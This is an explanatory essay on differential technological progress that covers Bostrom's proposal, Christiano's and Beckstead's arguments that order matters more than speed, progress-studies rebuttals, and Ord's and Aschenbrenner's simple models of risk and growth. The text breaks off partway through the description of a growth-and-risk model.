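# Differential technological progress: does the order in which technologies arrive matter more than the speed of progress?

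## What differential technological progress means and where the idea came from

Differential technological progress is the strategy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. Its advocates hold that humanity's long-term prospects depend less on how fast technology advances than on whether protective technologies (which make others safer, defend against them or replace them) arrive before the dangerous ones. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in 2002, and the two phrases mean the same thing. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good using evidence and argument, later took up the idea and developed it.

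Sensors, diagnostics, vaccines, antiviral drugs and protective gear are means to detect and stop a virus that somebody builds to spread unnoticed and then kill. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) described such a virus, with a long latency and high mortality, and cited a recent accident as evidence that people can make dangerous viruses without meaning to. Australian researchers who wanted a contraceptive virus for controlling mice had modified mousepox and produced a strain that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. The strain does not affect humans, but the researchers soon published their work in the open literature, and Bostrom reported a suspicion that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier.

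Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the protective tools become available in 20 years and the virus in 25. An attacker in year 25 then faces a world with five years' practice at catching outbreaks. If the dates are swapped, then for five years anyone able to build the virus can release it on people who have nothing to stop it with. The same technologies exist by year 30 in both cases. The gap, meaning the time by which the protective technology precedes the dangerous one, is plus five years in the first case and minus five in the second. Bringing both inventions forward by a decade would not change the gap in either case.

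A positive gap helps only if the tools work against the virus that appears. The mice had a vaccine, but it failed to protect half of them.

People may have acted on this idea long before it had a name. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg suggests the Mohists, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi in China's Warring States era, as a very early case. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking other states. They also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, in order to make aggressive war impractical.

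### Bostrom's alternative to giving technologies up

Bostrom presented an early version of his paper in April 2001, in Palo Alto, at a meeting of the Foresight Institute, which had long been interested in nanotechnology. Much of the paper lists ways humanity could come to a bad end, but Bostrom thought that trying to leave the dangerous technologies alone would fail. If a feasible technology has large commercial potential, he wrote, it is probably impossible to prevent its development. A ban is hard to enforce because the world has many independent powers that cannot fully monitor one another, and it is even harder when the technology needs neither rare materials nor large factories.

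He argued that an imperfect ban is sometimes the best anyone can do, as with ozone-destroying chemicals, but that a single breach of a ban on self-replicating nanobots, microscopic machines that copy themselves in the wild, could end humanity. He also didn't want to turn back from technological development, even if the world could agree to it. On his definitions, a humanity that never built a technological civilisation would already have suffered an existential disaster, because it would have lost most of what it could have become.

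That left the rate at which various technologies develop and, potentially, their sequence. Bostrom defined his proposal as "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", above all those that ease the hazards other technologies create. In biotechnology this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons and the means of delivering them. In nanotechnology it meant deploying defences before many independent powers could get hold of offensive capabilities, because once many parties share a secret it is extremely hard to stop it spreading further. Developments that advance offence and defence equally he counted as neutral for security, unless a country "we identify as responsible" makes them. (That exception hands a good deal to whoever does the identifying.)

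The definition calls for slowing some technologies as well as speeding up others, and Bostrom was serious about the slowing. He imagined a laboratory building a general-purpose molecular assembler at a time when dangerous replicators are far easier to make than any defence. He argued that states should then restrict the uses of assemblers until reliable countermeasures exist, by force as a last resort. He doubted that prohibitions would last, but he wanted delay where it could hold until protection was ready.

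### If a technology is bound to arrive

A policymaker who cuts a field's funding for fear of what it may lead to can expect to hear that the cut is futile, because someone will build the technology anyway if it is feasible. In *Superintelligence*, a book about machines that would surpass human intelligence, Bostrom (2014) remarked that almost nobody raises this objection to a funding increase, although it would apply just as well. One explanation he gave is self-serving bias among researchers. The other is national self-interest. Suppose a technology brings a small benefit to the country that develops it and a larger total harm to the world. If other countries will build it anyway, the harm will occur regardless, so even a fairly altruistic government may decide to develop the technology and gain the benefit.

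Bostrom was willing to grant a strong form of the premise, which he called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that as long as scientific and technological development does not effectively stop, people will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. He had proposed it some years before the book; the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Technological completion conjecture* cites a 2009 essay.

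Steering technological development can still matter even if the conjecture is true. Research might stop before it is complete, most obviously because of a catastrophe, and then the conjecture would not apply. More importantly, the conjecture contains no dates. Even if a killer virus and the vaccine against it will both exist some day, the vaccine could come five years before the virus or five years after. The conjecture also leaves open who develops each one and in what circumstances. The harm depends on these things, and Bostrom thought that funding and other policy instruments could change them. A technological determinist who believes that the order of arrival is also fixed needs a further argument.

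Bostrom accepted the conjecture for the sake of argument without trying to prove it. His case for steering still holds if the conjecture is false, and there would be more room to steer, since some dangerous technologies might never appear. He then stated a principle that keeps both halves of the 2002 definition and adds existential risk to each: retard harmful technologies, especially those that raise existential risk, and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that lower existential risks from nature or other technologies. Under this principle, a policy is as good as the advantage it gives wanted technologies over unwanted ones. Bostrom used the same wording again in 2019, according to the summary *Differential technological development* on the same forum.

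### Beyond technology

Some things that protect people are not technologies. In 2002, Bostrom named peace, international cooperation and the traditions that help democracies prosper as developments that would do good in almost any scenario. In 2012, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, who were working on the risks of advanced AI, introduced a broader term, differential intellectual progress. It means prioritizing intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it, so that wisdom, institutions and the understanding of risks advance faster than technological power.

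The wider notion includes some unexpected measures. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, an essay from a research group concerned with the far future, recommends liberal-arts education as one way to produce more reflective people. It adds that the humanities alone would not be enough, because people who hope to shape technology need to understand it deeply.

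In 2020, Michael Aird, a researcher in the effective altruist movement, distinguished a narrow sense of "technology", roughly the use of science to make useful things, from a broad sense that covers any means to a human purpose. Bostrom and most of those who followed him seem to use the narrow sense. Philosophical insights and changes in political institutions therefore do not count as differential technological progress, though they can count as differential intellectual progress. Aird also warned that it is often unclear in advance whether a technology will do more harm or more good. Many technologies are dual-use, meaning they can serve both harmful and protective ends, and later inventions can change how dangerous an earlier one is. For instance, the genome of a deadly virus is less dangerous to publish once everybody has the vaccine.

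### Existential risk, state risk and step risk

In 2002, Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where the bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A plague that left no survivors would qualify, but a world war with conventional weapons or a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade would not, because humanity could eventually recover from either. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* refers to humanity's potential for "desirable" development, which makes it clearer that a long but wretched future can count as a catastrophe.

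Much of the interest in such risks comes from longtermism, the view that improving the far future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. A longtermist donor might fund research that makes human extinction slightly less likely rather than treatment for malaria patients this year, reasoning that extinction would also prevent all later generations from existing.

Bostrom makes a related distinction between two ways to judge a policy. From the impersonal perspective, everyone counts equally, whenever they live, and additional happy lives have great value. From the person-affecting perspective, only people who already exist or will exist whatever the policy is count. Speed matters more from the person-affecting perspective, since a cure that arrives in fifty years does nothing for today's patients. Bostrom argues that order matters more than speed from the impersonal perspective,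 where that claim is strongest.

He also sorts risks by how they depend on time. A *state risk* builds up for as long as a condition lasts. A soldier is more likely to be hit by a sniper the longer he keeps his head above the parapet, and nuclear war becomes more likely the longer rival states coexist with no authority over them. Asteroid impacts are a natural example. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives an estimate of about one collision every 500,000 years with a body at least a kilometre across. That is about a 1 in 5,000 chance per century and 1 in 500 per millennium, although a body would probably have to be larger than a kilometre to cause human extinction.

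A *step risk* comes once, with a transition, and ends when the transition does. A faster transition is not necessarily safer, just as running across a minefield at double speed does not halve the danger. Bostrom's main example is the creation of superintelligence, if it happens fast. The danger would depend on what people had prepared beforehand, and perhaps hardly at all on whether the transition took twenty milliseconds or twenty hours.

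A negative gap creates its own state risk. If the virus comes first and the chance that somebody releases it is 2 per cent a year (again an invented figure), the chance of a release within five years is $1 - 0.98^5$, or nearly 10 per cent. Shortening the gap to two and a half years roughly halves that chance.

Bostrom imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything, and observes that it would only relabel the units of time. Real accelerations speed up only some things. If research goes faster but asteroids arrive no more often, humanity spends fewer years exposed before it learns to deflect them, so the total state risk falls. A step risk depends on how prepared people are when the step comes, so an acceleration helps if it speeds up preparation more than the technology, and harms if it does the reverse.

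### What "slower" can mean

People who want a technology to come more slowly may want different things. Aird (2021), in *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now*, starts with someone who wants major advances in synthetic biology to come in 50 years instead of 5, and asks what the extra time is for.

The purpose of the delay may be to get a better order. In that case, the 45 years matter only because they could change the chance that some specific protective development arrives first. If that chance is the same at 5 years as at 50, the delay gains nothing. One reader of Aird's post suggested, for example, that it would be good to have decent screening mechanisms before cheap benchtop machines that print DNA.

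Or the person may care about gradualness, which means many small steps instead of a few large jumps, whenever they come. Small steps provide warnings and let people work on safety when they can already see roughly what the technology will look like. The same reader suggested gene drives, genetic changes built to spread through a wild population, as a case where a slow roll-out would give people time to watch what happens. A later arrival is only weak evidence of a gradual one, and it can even make a large jump more likely. In Aird's example, AI software comes late, after a lot of computing hardware has accumulated for it to run on, so the jump is bigger.

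Finally, the person may just want the technology to arrive later. Delay gives people more time for all kinds of protective work, including norms, governance and efforts that nobody has singled out yet. Aird calls this protection less targeted than getting two particular technologies in the right order, but also less brittle. Scientists who ask for a society-wide conversation before anyone edits heritable human genes want delay for this reason.

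These aims call for different actions. Someone who wants the protective technology to arrive first can speed it up and leave the dangerous one alone. Someone who wants gradual progress would do better to ask developers to slow down after a breakthrough. Someone who wants the dangerous technology to arrive later has to slow progress towards it, which many people who favour protective research would not support.

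People take four positions on what to do. Some agree with Bostrom that the order in which technologies arrive matters more than the overall speed of progress. Others argue that faster progress across the board lowers risk, because it shortens the dangerous period and pays for protection. A third group wants to slow the dangerous fields directly, rather than hope that protective research will stay ahead of them. A fourth group holds that nobody can choose the order.

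## The argument that order matters more than speed

In *On progress and prosperity*, Paul Christiano (2014), a computer scientist who later became known for his research on AI safety, rated differential intellectual progress roughly ten times more important than progress in general. He gave no calculation for this figure, which is a judgement. He accepted that progress in science, technology and the economy has made people's lives longer and more comfortable, and has left societies better able to cope with trouble. But he disputed an inference he often heard from academics, engineers and philanthropists, that speeding up progress will therefore do a great deal of good over the very long run.

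His reasons do not depend on a forecast about AI or any other technology. He thought he could have made the same argument in 1500, when somewhat more of the total danger came from nature.

### Why past gains are weak evidence about the far future

Christiano had a simple explanation for why technological progress and better lives have gone together in the past. Better technology improves the lives of the people who have it, and it also helps them develop the next technology. These two mechanisms account for the historical record, so the record is a guide to the future only while both keep working.

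In any long human history, technological progress must slow almost to nothing long before the end. Christiano cited a calculation by the economist Robin Hanson: if growth continued at a hundredth of its present rate for a hundredth of the sun's remaining life, each atom in the galaxy would have to be worth about $10^{140}$ times as much as modern society. (The true figure is far larger. Growth of 0.02 per cent a year over fifty million years multiplies an economy by a number with more than four thousand digits.) Christiano called the world after this slowdown "saturated". Technology then has little left to add, and it no longer matters how early people started.

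Suppose technology will reach its limit in the year 3000, and people will then live on for a million years. A burst of faster progress moves that date up to 2990. Everyone alive in the meantime gains, some a great deal, but a person born in the year 50,000 has the same medicine and machines either way. Christiano's own example was replacing the world of 1800 with the world of 1900. The next hundred years would be much more pleasant, and afterwards the same things would happen a century sooner.

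One reader of the essay pointed out that this argument omits a benefit. If the world skips a year of the twenty-first century, it gets an extra year of the saturated world at the other end, which could be extremely valuable. This holds only if humanity ends on a fixed date, rather than a year sooner as well, a distinction that Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) examines. Even with a fixed date, one extra year is a millionth of a million-year future. Someone in the same discussion similarly replied that starting earlier lets people reach only slightly more of the universe's resources, so most of anyone's long-run influence comes from changing the chance that there is a long future.

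### Problems that come with progress

Saturation is a reason to think that speed matters little to distant generations, but it does not imply that order matters much. To conclude that order matters, Christiano also needed a claim about where the dangers come from.

He cited Holden Karnofsky, of the charity evaluator GiveWell, as having written in favour of progress in general, and agreed with many of Karnofsky's points. GiveWell's *Empowerment and catastrophic risk* argues that faster global development raises the odds of an extremely bright future relative to one worse than the present. Natural threats provide some support for this, because economic and technological progress clearly reduces the risk from asteroids, supervolcanoes and natural pandemics without making them worse.

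Christiano replied that natural threats are a small part of the total. Asteroids and supervolcanoes are rare, stars burn out very slowly, and human activity is the main cause of rapid climate change. People create almost every problem that could permanently change human affairs. He thought that, apart from climate change and a particularly bad nuclear war, people can barely do irreversible damage yet. Most of the danger will arrive with new technology. Faster progress gives people better ways to cope with these problems, but it also brings the problems closer almost as fast.

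How fast people gain the ability to create problems relative to the ability to solve them therefore matters more than the overall speed of progress. It is hard to tell from history which developments add to which ability, because so many things have grown together. Christiano allowed for some odd possibilities. Technology might create value while accumulating wealth destroys it, in which case it would be best to be as poor as possible for a given level of technology. Or population growth might be bad and everything else good.

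He also considered the possibility that progress will stop in a particular year, such as 2100, and that the level reached by then will determine the whole future. Speed would then be decisive. He found this implausible because almost anything that could halt progress depends on what people do and what technology they have, rather than on the date.

A more serious possibility is that fast progress makes a society work better, so that it handles each new problem more competently. Christiano separated the effects of wealth from the effects of growth. A rich society may well be better at handling a dangerous technology, but it will be equally rich when it reaches that technology whether it took fifty years or a hundred. An argument for speed therefore needs evidence that growing quickly improves people's conduct beyond the effect of being rich. Christiano granted that some evidence suggested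 faster progress makes people nicer, but he thought it speculative and hard to separate from the effect of wealth.

### The cost to people alive now

Christiano disliked this conclusion. He believed that society greatly underestimates the benefits of economic and technological progress, and that an altruist who cared only about the next few generations should probably make progress an overwhelming priority. He accepted the ordinary argument for progress as the dominant consideration over the next hundred years, and perhaps the next five hundred. He rejected it overall only because he expected very many people to live after that, and gave each of them nearly as much weight as a person alive now.

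He called the disagreement painful. Slowing growth leaves people alive today, and their children and grandchildren, materially worse off, and he was uncomfortable about hurting those around him for a greater total good. He also expected strangers to assume that anyone arguing against progress had failed to notice how much good it does. Because so few people shared his view, he remained hesitant about it.

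The practical consequences he listed are milder than the theory might suggest, and none of them is a proposal to stop anything. Relieving poverty is good for people over the next two centuries, but he saw little reason to think it makes the very long run better. Faster progress in AI would greatly benefit the present generation, but he thought understanding where AI is heading was probably more important. He preferred work on human judgement and collective decision-making to work on automation. A reader suggested that speed sometimes matters, as when faster work on AI safety makes AI turn out better. The reply was that speeding up one particular technology already counts as differential progress.

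Another reader objected that the argument proves too much. If the far future is so important, then deworming, animal welfare and civil liberties look just as negligible as general growth, so the reader asked why growth should be singled out. The objection is fair up to a point. General growth is a special case only because many people defend it as good for the long run, while few defend deworming on that ground.

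### Moving along a path and changing it

The 2014 essay was a second attempt at an argument Christiano (2013) had already made in *How useful is “Progress”?*, that faster progress brings people to a destination sooner but doesn't change the destination. In *Link blog on effective altruism*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, he explained the idea geometrically. He treated any action as the sum of two changes. One is parallel to progress and moves the world further in the direction it was already going. The other is orthogonal, at right angles to that direction. For someone who cares about everyone equally, whenever they live, the orthogonal change will typically have a much larger effect. A grant to a vaccine laboratory, for instance, adds a little to economic growth and also moves the vaccine forward relative to the virus.

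Someone in that discussion complained that the argument was circular because it seemed to assume its conclusion, that progress has almost no net value. Christiano replied that he had made assumptions only about how much the next year's events matter in themselves, though he admitted that the argument felt like begging the question and that he had chronic difficulty explaining it. Christiano's *Taxonomy of change* (2013) helps clarify the argument by treating the combined effect of everything that happens in a year as roughly neutral. Some of what happens is bad, such as disasters and the depletion of natural resources, so the rest must be good enough to make up for it. A year's technological progress can therefore be worth a lot even if advancing *everything* by a year is worth very little. The assumption of neutrality still needs a defence, which the saturation argument partly provides.

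He said that if the analysis was right, it would make him reconsider how useful his own scientific work was.

The philosopher Nick Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), developed a fuller vocabulary for the same distinction. It defined the world's development trajectory as a rough summary of how the future unfolds, which can be pictured as a set of graphs over time. The graphs show how rich and how happy people are, which technologies they have, and how far science and culture have developed. A good deed can have proximate benefits, such as a child's recovered sight. It can also speed up development, because the child grows up to be more productive and the economy reaches each stage very slightly earlier. Or it can change the trajectory, so that the graphs take a different shape.

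Beckstead's example of a speed-up is Edison's light bulb, which someone else would have invented later if Edison had not. The United States Constitution is a trajectory change, because a particular group of men wrote it, it could easily have been different, and later generations have found it hard to alter. Preventing human extinction would be the extreme case of a trajectory change.

Edison's case also shows how closely speed and order are connected. An inventor who brings only one device forward by five years also changes the gap between that device and every other technology by five years. This may hardly matter for light bulbs, but for a vaccine and the virus it protects against, it could decide whether there is an outbreak. In that case, speeding up one field has caused a trajectory change.

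Beckstead compared the value of speeding up development with that of reducing existential risk. He gave humanity at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting a billion years and, if it does, at least a 1 per cent chance of lasting 100 trillion. Together, these estimates imply an expected future of at least ten billion years. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million is then worth 10,000 expected years of civilisation, whereas he thought people could realistically speed up technological and moral progress by decades at best.

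This result depends almost entirely on the one-in-ten-thousand chance of an enormously long future. If humanity's expected future were instead a million years, a one-in-a-million cut in risk would add only one year, and speeding up progress by a decade could be worth more, provided the end date stayed the same. Larger cuts in risk would still be worth more than the speed-up. Beckstead also left out the ripple effects of faster development, which are the indirect consequences that spread from person to person, and he acknowledged that nobody knows how large they are or how often they are good.

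The calculation also needs some ethical assumptions, mainly that the value of good periods of history adds up and that a good period is worth as much late as early. In a conversation with Muehlhauser (2013), *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Beckstead defended the first assumption with a thought experiment. World leaders decide to build an asteroid-deflection system. Scientists then discover that many people with wonderful lives once existed in an unreachable region of spacetime, and the leaders conclude that the system now matters much less because the universe already contains so much value. Their conclusion seems absurd, but it follows if each additional good period counts for less than the one before. Beckstead thought his case would fail on a strict person-affecting view, or if the value of additional good periods has a ceiling or falls off very sharply. He found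 these views less plausible than his own.

### The argument as a formula

A small model makes the claim about risk exact. Let $x$ be the level of technology and $v$ the speed of progress, in units of technology per year. Passing through new technology carries a step risk of $r(x)$ for each unit of progress, and living at level $x$ carries a state risk of $s(x)$ for each year. A small advance $dx$ takes $dx/v$ years, so the risk incurred along the way is

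$$r(x)\,dx + \frac{s(x)}{v}\,dx.$$

To survive the whole journey, humanity has to survive every small advance. Multiplying all those chances together, from the present level $x_0$ to a level $x_1$ at which the danger is over, gives

$$P(\text{survival}) = \exp\left(-\int_{x_0}^{x_1}\left[r(x)+\frac{s(x)}{v}\right]dx\right).$$

Doubling the speed of all progress halves the contribution of state risk, because humanity spends half as many years at each level, but leaves that of step risk unchanged. Even infinite speed could raise the chance of survival only to $\exp(-\int r(x)\,dx)$, since the dangerous inventions still have to be made, each with the same risk.

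The order in which technologies arrive affects $r$. A single number for the level of technology can't show this, so imagine a map on which protective technology increases to the north and dangerous technology to the east. The world starts in the south-west corner and ends in the north-east, with everything invented. If it goes north first, its defences are ready before it meets the dangers. Faster progress across the board takes the world along the same route in less time, while differential progress changes the route and therefore the step risk at each point.

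The route can also change $s$, because a negative gap adds state risk for as long as it lasts. Developing the technologies in the right order removes this added risk, while faster progress only shortens the time it lasts.

### An invented example

Suppose that a future technology carries a 10 per cent risk of existential catastrophe if it arrives when people have no protection against it, and a 4 per cent risk if they already have it. Suppose the state risk from all other sources is 0.01 per cent a year. Developing the protection first lowers the total risk by 6 percentage points. Bringing all progress forward by ten years, with the order unchanged, removes ten years of state risk and so lowers the total by 0.1 percentage points. Changing the order reduces risk sixty times as much as the ten-year speed-up in this example, but that ratio depends on the numbers chosen.

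The two are equal when the state risk is about 0.6 per cent a year, since that adds up to 6 points over ten years. (The formula compounds the risks instead of adding them, and gives 0.65 per cent.) This rate is high enough to give humanity about a 45 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe in a century, even without any new technology. By comparison, Bostrom's estimate for asteroid collisions is 0.0002 per cent a year.

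Nobody can choose between reversing the order outright and advancing the whole world's progress by ten years. A research programme may only make it slightly more likely that the protection comes first. If it raises that chance by one percentage point, it reduces the risk by a hundredth of 6 percentage points, or 0.06 points. If state risk is 0.01 per cent a year, advancing all of the world's progress by six years would reduce the risk by the same amount.

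### What the result depends on

One assumption is that state risk is low. The risk from natural disasters probably is, but state risk also includes nuclear arsenals and any dangerous technology that has already arrived without adequate protection. Someone who thinks these create a 1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe every year should value a ten-year speed-up more than the change of order in the example, but only if they also believe that progress will end the exposure. If nuclear arsenals remain just as dangerous at every later level of technology, reaching those levels sooner does not reduce the risk from the arsenals.

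The other assumption is that preparation keeps pace with technology, so that $r$ depends on the level of technology and not on how fast people reach it. This is reasonable if preparation consists of research that accelerates along with everything else, but less so if it means negotiating treaties or training inspectors, which may take a fixed number of years. Doubling the speed would then halve the preparation available at each level and raise $r$, which is one of the main reasons for wanting to slow dangerous fields. But if fast growth makes people more cooperative, as some defenders of progress think, then $r$ falls as $v$ rises and speed is worth more than the formula implies.

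### Can people change the direction of progress?

In the comments on the 2014 essay, one critic argued for speed. He thought the main constraints on humanity came from outside, from asteroids, supervolcanoes and perhaps contact with aliens. The timing of such events doesn't depend on human progress, but whether people survive them depends on what technology they have by then. He added that even a very rare event can be certain to happen eventually.

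Christiano put the combined yearly risk from these at less than 0.01 per cent, and thought human activity was already the larger danger because of nuclear war and climate change. The critic replied that even 0.01 per cent is not small. If progress continues for another thousand years, it adds up to about a 10 per cent chance that one of these events happens while people are still advancing, and their level of technology at that point could determine the whole future.

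Christiano answered that the thousand years don't affect the value of going faster. Suppose the yearly risk lasts for $T$ years and then disappears. Advancing progress by one year cuts the exposure to $T-1$ years, which removes one year's risk, 0.01 per cent, whether $T$ is a hundred or ten thousand. This has the same effect as pausing every natural threat for a year. The critic basically agreed, and said he had used the larger number only to show how much was at stake.

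Christiano's arithmetic is right for a one-off gain of a year, but a lasting increase in speed would reduce the risk much more. If progress ran twice as fast for the whole period, the thousand years would become five hundred and the total risk would fall from about 9.5 to 4.9 per cent. That reduction is close to the one from changing the order in the invented example. But doubling the world's rate of progress for centuries is far beyond what any donor or researcher could do.

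Christiano then argued that cutting the coming year's risk from natural disasters by 1 per cent is about as good as making all progress 1 per cent faster for that year. The world spends vastly more on progress than on preparing for such disasters, so he would have been surprised if spending more on progress were the cheaper way to get the benefit. Another reader extended this to man-made risks, arguing that it would probably be easier to increase the resources devoted to them by 1 per cent than to increase prosperity by 1 per cent, because far fewer people are working on them. A questioner made a similar point years later in *AMA*, a public question session with Jason Crawford of The Roots of Progress, adding that markets can be expected to neglect work on the long-term trajectory more than they neglect growth.

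The critic's main objection was that people can reliably make progress faster, as past examples show, but that he knew of no case where an extra attempt to change its *direction* had worked. He also did not see how anyone could be confident that a new direction was better. He concluded that outside threats deserved priority even if they were no larger than man-made ones, as long as they were significant and easier to do something about.

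Christiano thought research on institutions, human cognition and decision-making had already had successes and had room for more. He added that even saving money now to spend later, when the yearly risk might be higher, would probably do more good than general progress. The critic did not dispute that, though he thought there were better ways than saving to have resources ready when needed.

With these invented numbers, steering does not have to work very well to be worthwhile. Speeding up progress by a year saves 0.01 of a point, while having protection arrive first saves 6. So a project aimed at order beats one that speeds up the whole world's progress by a year if it adds more than about one in 600 to the chance that protection comes first. The critic's doubt about direction is harder to answer with arithmetic. If people cannot tell protective technologies from dangerous ones, some of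 their efforts will make the order worse, and the net effect could be zero or negative. Historical evidence is needed to judge whether anyone has ever steered technology successfully.

The critic asked whether the same reasoning would have held in 1800 or 1900, or whether humanity had since passed some tipping point. One reader answered that improving institutional decision-making would almost certainly have been better then than working on specific risks, and might well have been better than general progress too, but he had little idea what that would mean in practice. Another suggested international cooperation and better practices in governments and legal systems, but admitted that easy, concrete examples were hard to find because people have usually carried them out already.

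## The argument that faster progress lowers risk

Progress studies is a loose movement of writers, economists and technologists who study the sources of scientific, technological and economic progress and want more of it. In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!*, Collier and Crawford debate how it differs from effective altruism. Crawford argues that nothing has saved more lives or relieved more suffering than science, technology and capitalism, which also gave people things they hadn't known to ask for, such as the telephone and the aeroplane. He also thinks progress is fragile, because most inventive periods in history were brief, the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going, and he sees signs of a slowdown over roughly the last fifty years. He worries that progress will stop, whereas effective altruists tend to assume it will continue whatever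 they do and worry about where it leads.

He also distrusts the reasoning that makes order look more important than speed. Effective altruists will put a probability on almost anything and follow a model even when its conclusion conflicts with intuition. People in the progress movement are more likely to say that some possibilities are too poorly understood to be given probabilities, and that nobody knows what the distant future holds or how to influence it. Clara Collier partly agrees. She is not a longtermist, and she doubts that she has good ways to influence the world in a million years. But she thinks people can say something useful about technologies that may arrive in the next few decades. She also thinks building a model is worthwhile even if she discards the answer, because it forces her to check her instincts against facts.

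Crawford says there is "not a single dial of progress" and that society should steer between technologies. But he hears much more advocacy of differential progress in the abstract than analysis of what to do in a particular field, and he thinks that without such analysis the advocacy slides into calls to slow everything down. Collier answers with the biologist Kevin Esvelt's projects: security protocols for machines that make DNA, observatories that look for viruses in wastewater, and ultraviolet light that kills germs. Each of these is a new technology, so even someone who cares only about the order in which technologies arrive needs progress in some fields. Crawford and Collier disagree mostly about what to do when nobody can tell which technologies are protective, and Crawford's default in that case is to go faster.

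### A civilisation with centuries left

The saturation argument, that an early start makes no lasting difference, assumes that people will still exist in the distant future. Tyler Cowen, an economist whose work helped inspire the progress movement, guessed half-jokingly in a talk at Stanford that advanced civilisation has another 600 or 700 years left.

Growth matters a great deal over 600 years, since an economy that grows by 3 per cent a year ends up about 350 times as large as one that grows by 2 per cent. Safety is worth less than it would be if civilisation had longer left. Removing a 1 per cent chance of extinction saves six years of civilisation in expectation if 600 years remain, compared with 10,000 years if a million remain. Cowen still favours spending more on existential risk than the world does now, but he doesn't think people should always choose the safest option.

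The weakness in this argument is that the 600 years depend on the risk in question. If the risk is constant, an expected 650 years means that civilisation has about a 0.15 per cent chance of ending each year, or 14 per cent each century. Halving the annual risk would add 650 years to that expectation. Cowen's horizon therefore favours growth over safety only if people can do little to reduce the risk, and he is pessimistic about their ability to do so.

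Crawford doesn't share the assumption. He hopes civilisation will last for millions or billions of years. His preference for growth comes more from concern for people who exist now than for people who might exist in the future. He is also wary of any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous number of future lives.

Even on a short horizon, the effect of faster growth depends on what ends civilisation. Suppose civilisation would end after 600 years of 2 per cent growth because it would then reach a fatal level of technology. At 3 per cent growth, it would reach that level in about 400 years.

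### What brings the end

Toby Ord, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, turned this point into a general argument in his essay *On the Value of Advancing Progress*. He imagines a burst of progress that permanently puts all of civilisation a year ahead, including its science, economy, culture and morals. Most people would expect this to be good, since life has tended to get better and everyone would reach the better years sooner.

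To check, one needs a measure of the whole future. In Ord's *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory*, it is the area under a curve. Let $v(t)$ be how well humanity is doing at time $t$, with the present at $t=0$ and the end at $t=T$. The value of the future is then

$$V=\int_0^T v(t)\,dt.$$

Moving progress forward by $d$ years replaces $v(t)$ with $v(t+d)$. If humanity still ends at $T$, the change in value is

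$$\int_0^T v(t+d)\,dt-\int_0^T v(t)\,dt=\int_T^{T+d}v(t)\,dt-\int_0^d v(t)\,dt\approx d\,\bigl(v(T)-v(0)\bigr).$$

People skip $d$ years at today's standard and get $d$ extra years at the final standard, which may be far higher. But if the end also comes $d$ years sooner, the change is

$$\int_0^{T-d} v(t+d)\,dt-\int_0^T v(t)\,dt=-\int_0^d v(t)\,dt\approx -d\,v(0).$$

Now they skip the same years and gain nothing. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better. The listener reaches the great songs sooner, but misses one song and hears nothing extra.

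Whether faster progress is good or bad in the long run depends on what ends civilisation. The timing of an asteroid impact or the death of the sun doesn't depend on progress, so a civilisation that advances faster will have achieved more by then. But if civilisation is destroyed by its own invention, faster progress brings the end closer. Ord puts the premature exhaustion of resources and the slow build-up of bureaucracy or decadence in this second group. Centuries of rising living standards don't show which kind of ending to expect, because they would precede either. The saturation argument implies that the long-run benefit of speed is small, whereas Ord's argument implies that it can be negative.

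Ord does not claim that progress is bad. Let $p$ be the chance that the end date is fixed. The expected change is about $d\,(p\,v(T)-v(0))$, so advancing progress is worthwhile if $p$ is greater than $v(0)/v(T)$. If the final years are ten times as good as the present, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. Ord thinks this is a promising way to defend the case for progress, but it requires a believable way for humanity to reach a fixed end date, which means surviving everything people might invent before then.

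Some defenders of growth reply that stagnation makes a society unstable, and that steady growth of 3 to 5 per cent keeps it from collapsing. Ord finds this argument plausible but limited, because it supports speeding up an economy growing at 2 per cent but may count against speeding up one growing at 5 per cent.

He sees more promise in advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. He draws the uncomfortable inference that if advancing everything together is harmful but advancing some parts is good, then advancing the other parts must be worse than advancing everything. Weapons and large-scale resource use depend on science, technology and wealth, so people might have to favour moral and institutional progress, and perhaps even delay the rest.

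There is another possibility, which Ord mentions in his notes, and the best case for speed rests on it. The danger may be a state risk, like the one from nuclear arsenals, that lasts until the world finds a way out. Leaping ahead then skips years of danger as well as years of life. Let $h$ be the chance of catastrophe in the coming year, and let $V$ now stand for the *expected* value of the future. Skipping $d$ years costs about $d\,v(0)$ and avoids a chance $hd$ of losing $V$, so the net change is about

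$$d\,\bigl(hV-v(0)\bigr).$$

If the yearly risk is 0.1 per cent, the leap is worthwhile when the expected future is worth more than a thousand years at today's standard. Longtermists believe it is worth much more than that, so under this model they should favour faster progress.

### How wealth could buy safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner developed this picture into an economic model in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019). He suggested that humanity may be in a "time of perils", with enough technology to destroy itself but not yet enough wealth to spend much on safety. *Securing posterity*, in Works in Progress, explains that richer people value their lives more highly relative to an extra purchase, so they move resources from consumption to safety. Risk rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who proposed one for inequality.

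Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, rebuilt the model. Technology $A$ grows at a constant rate and sets the most that people could consume. A planner chooses the fraction $x$ that they do consume, and gives up the rest for safety, either by paying for things like pandemic detection or by banning risky production. The yearly risk is

$$\delta=\bar\delta A^{\alpha}x^{\beta},\qquad \beta>\alpha>0,\quad \beta>1.$$

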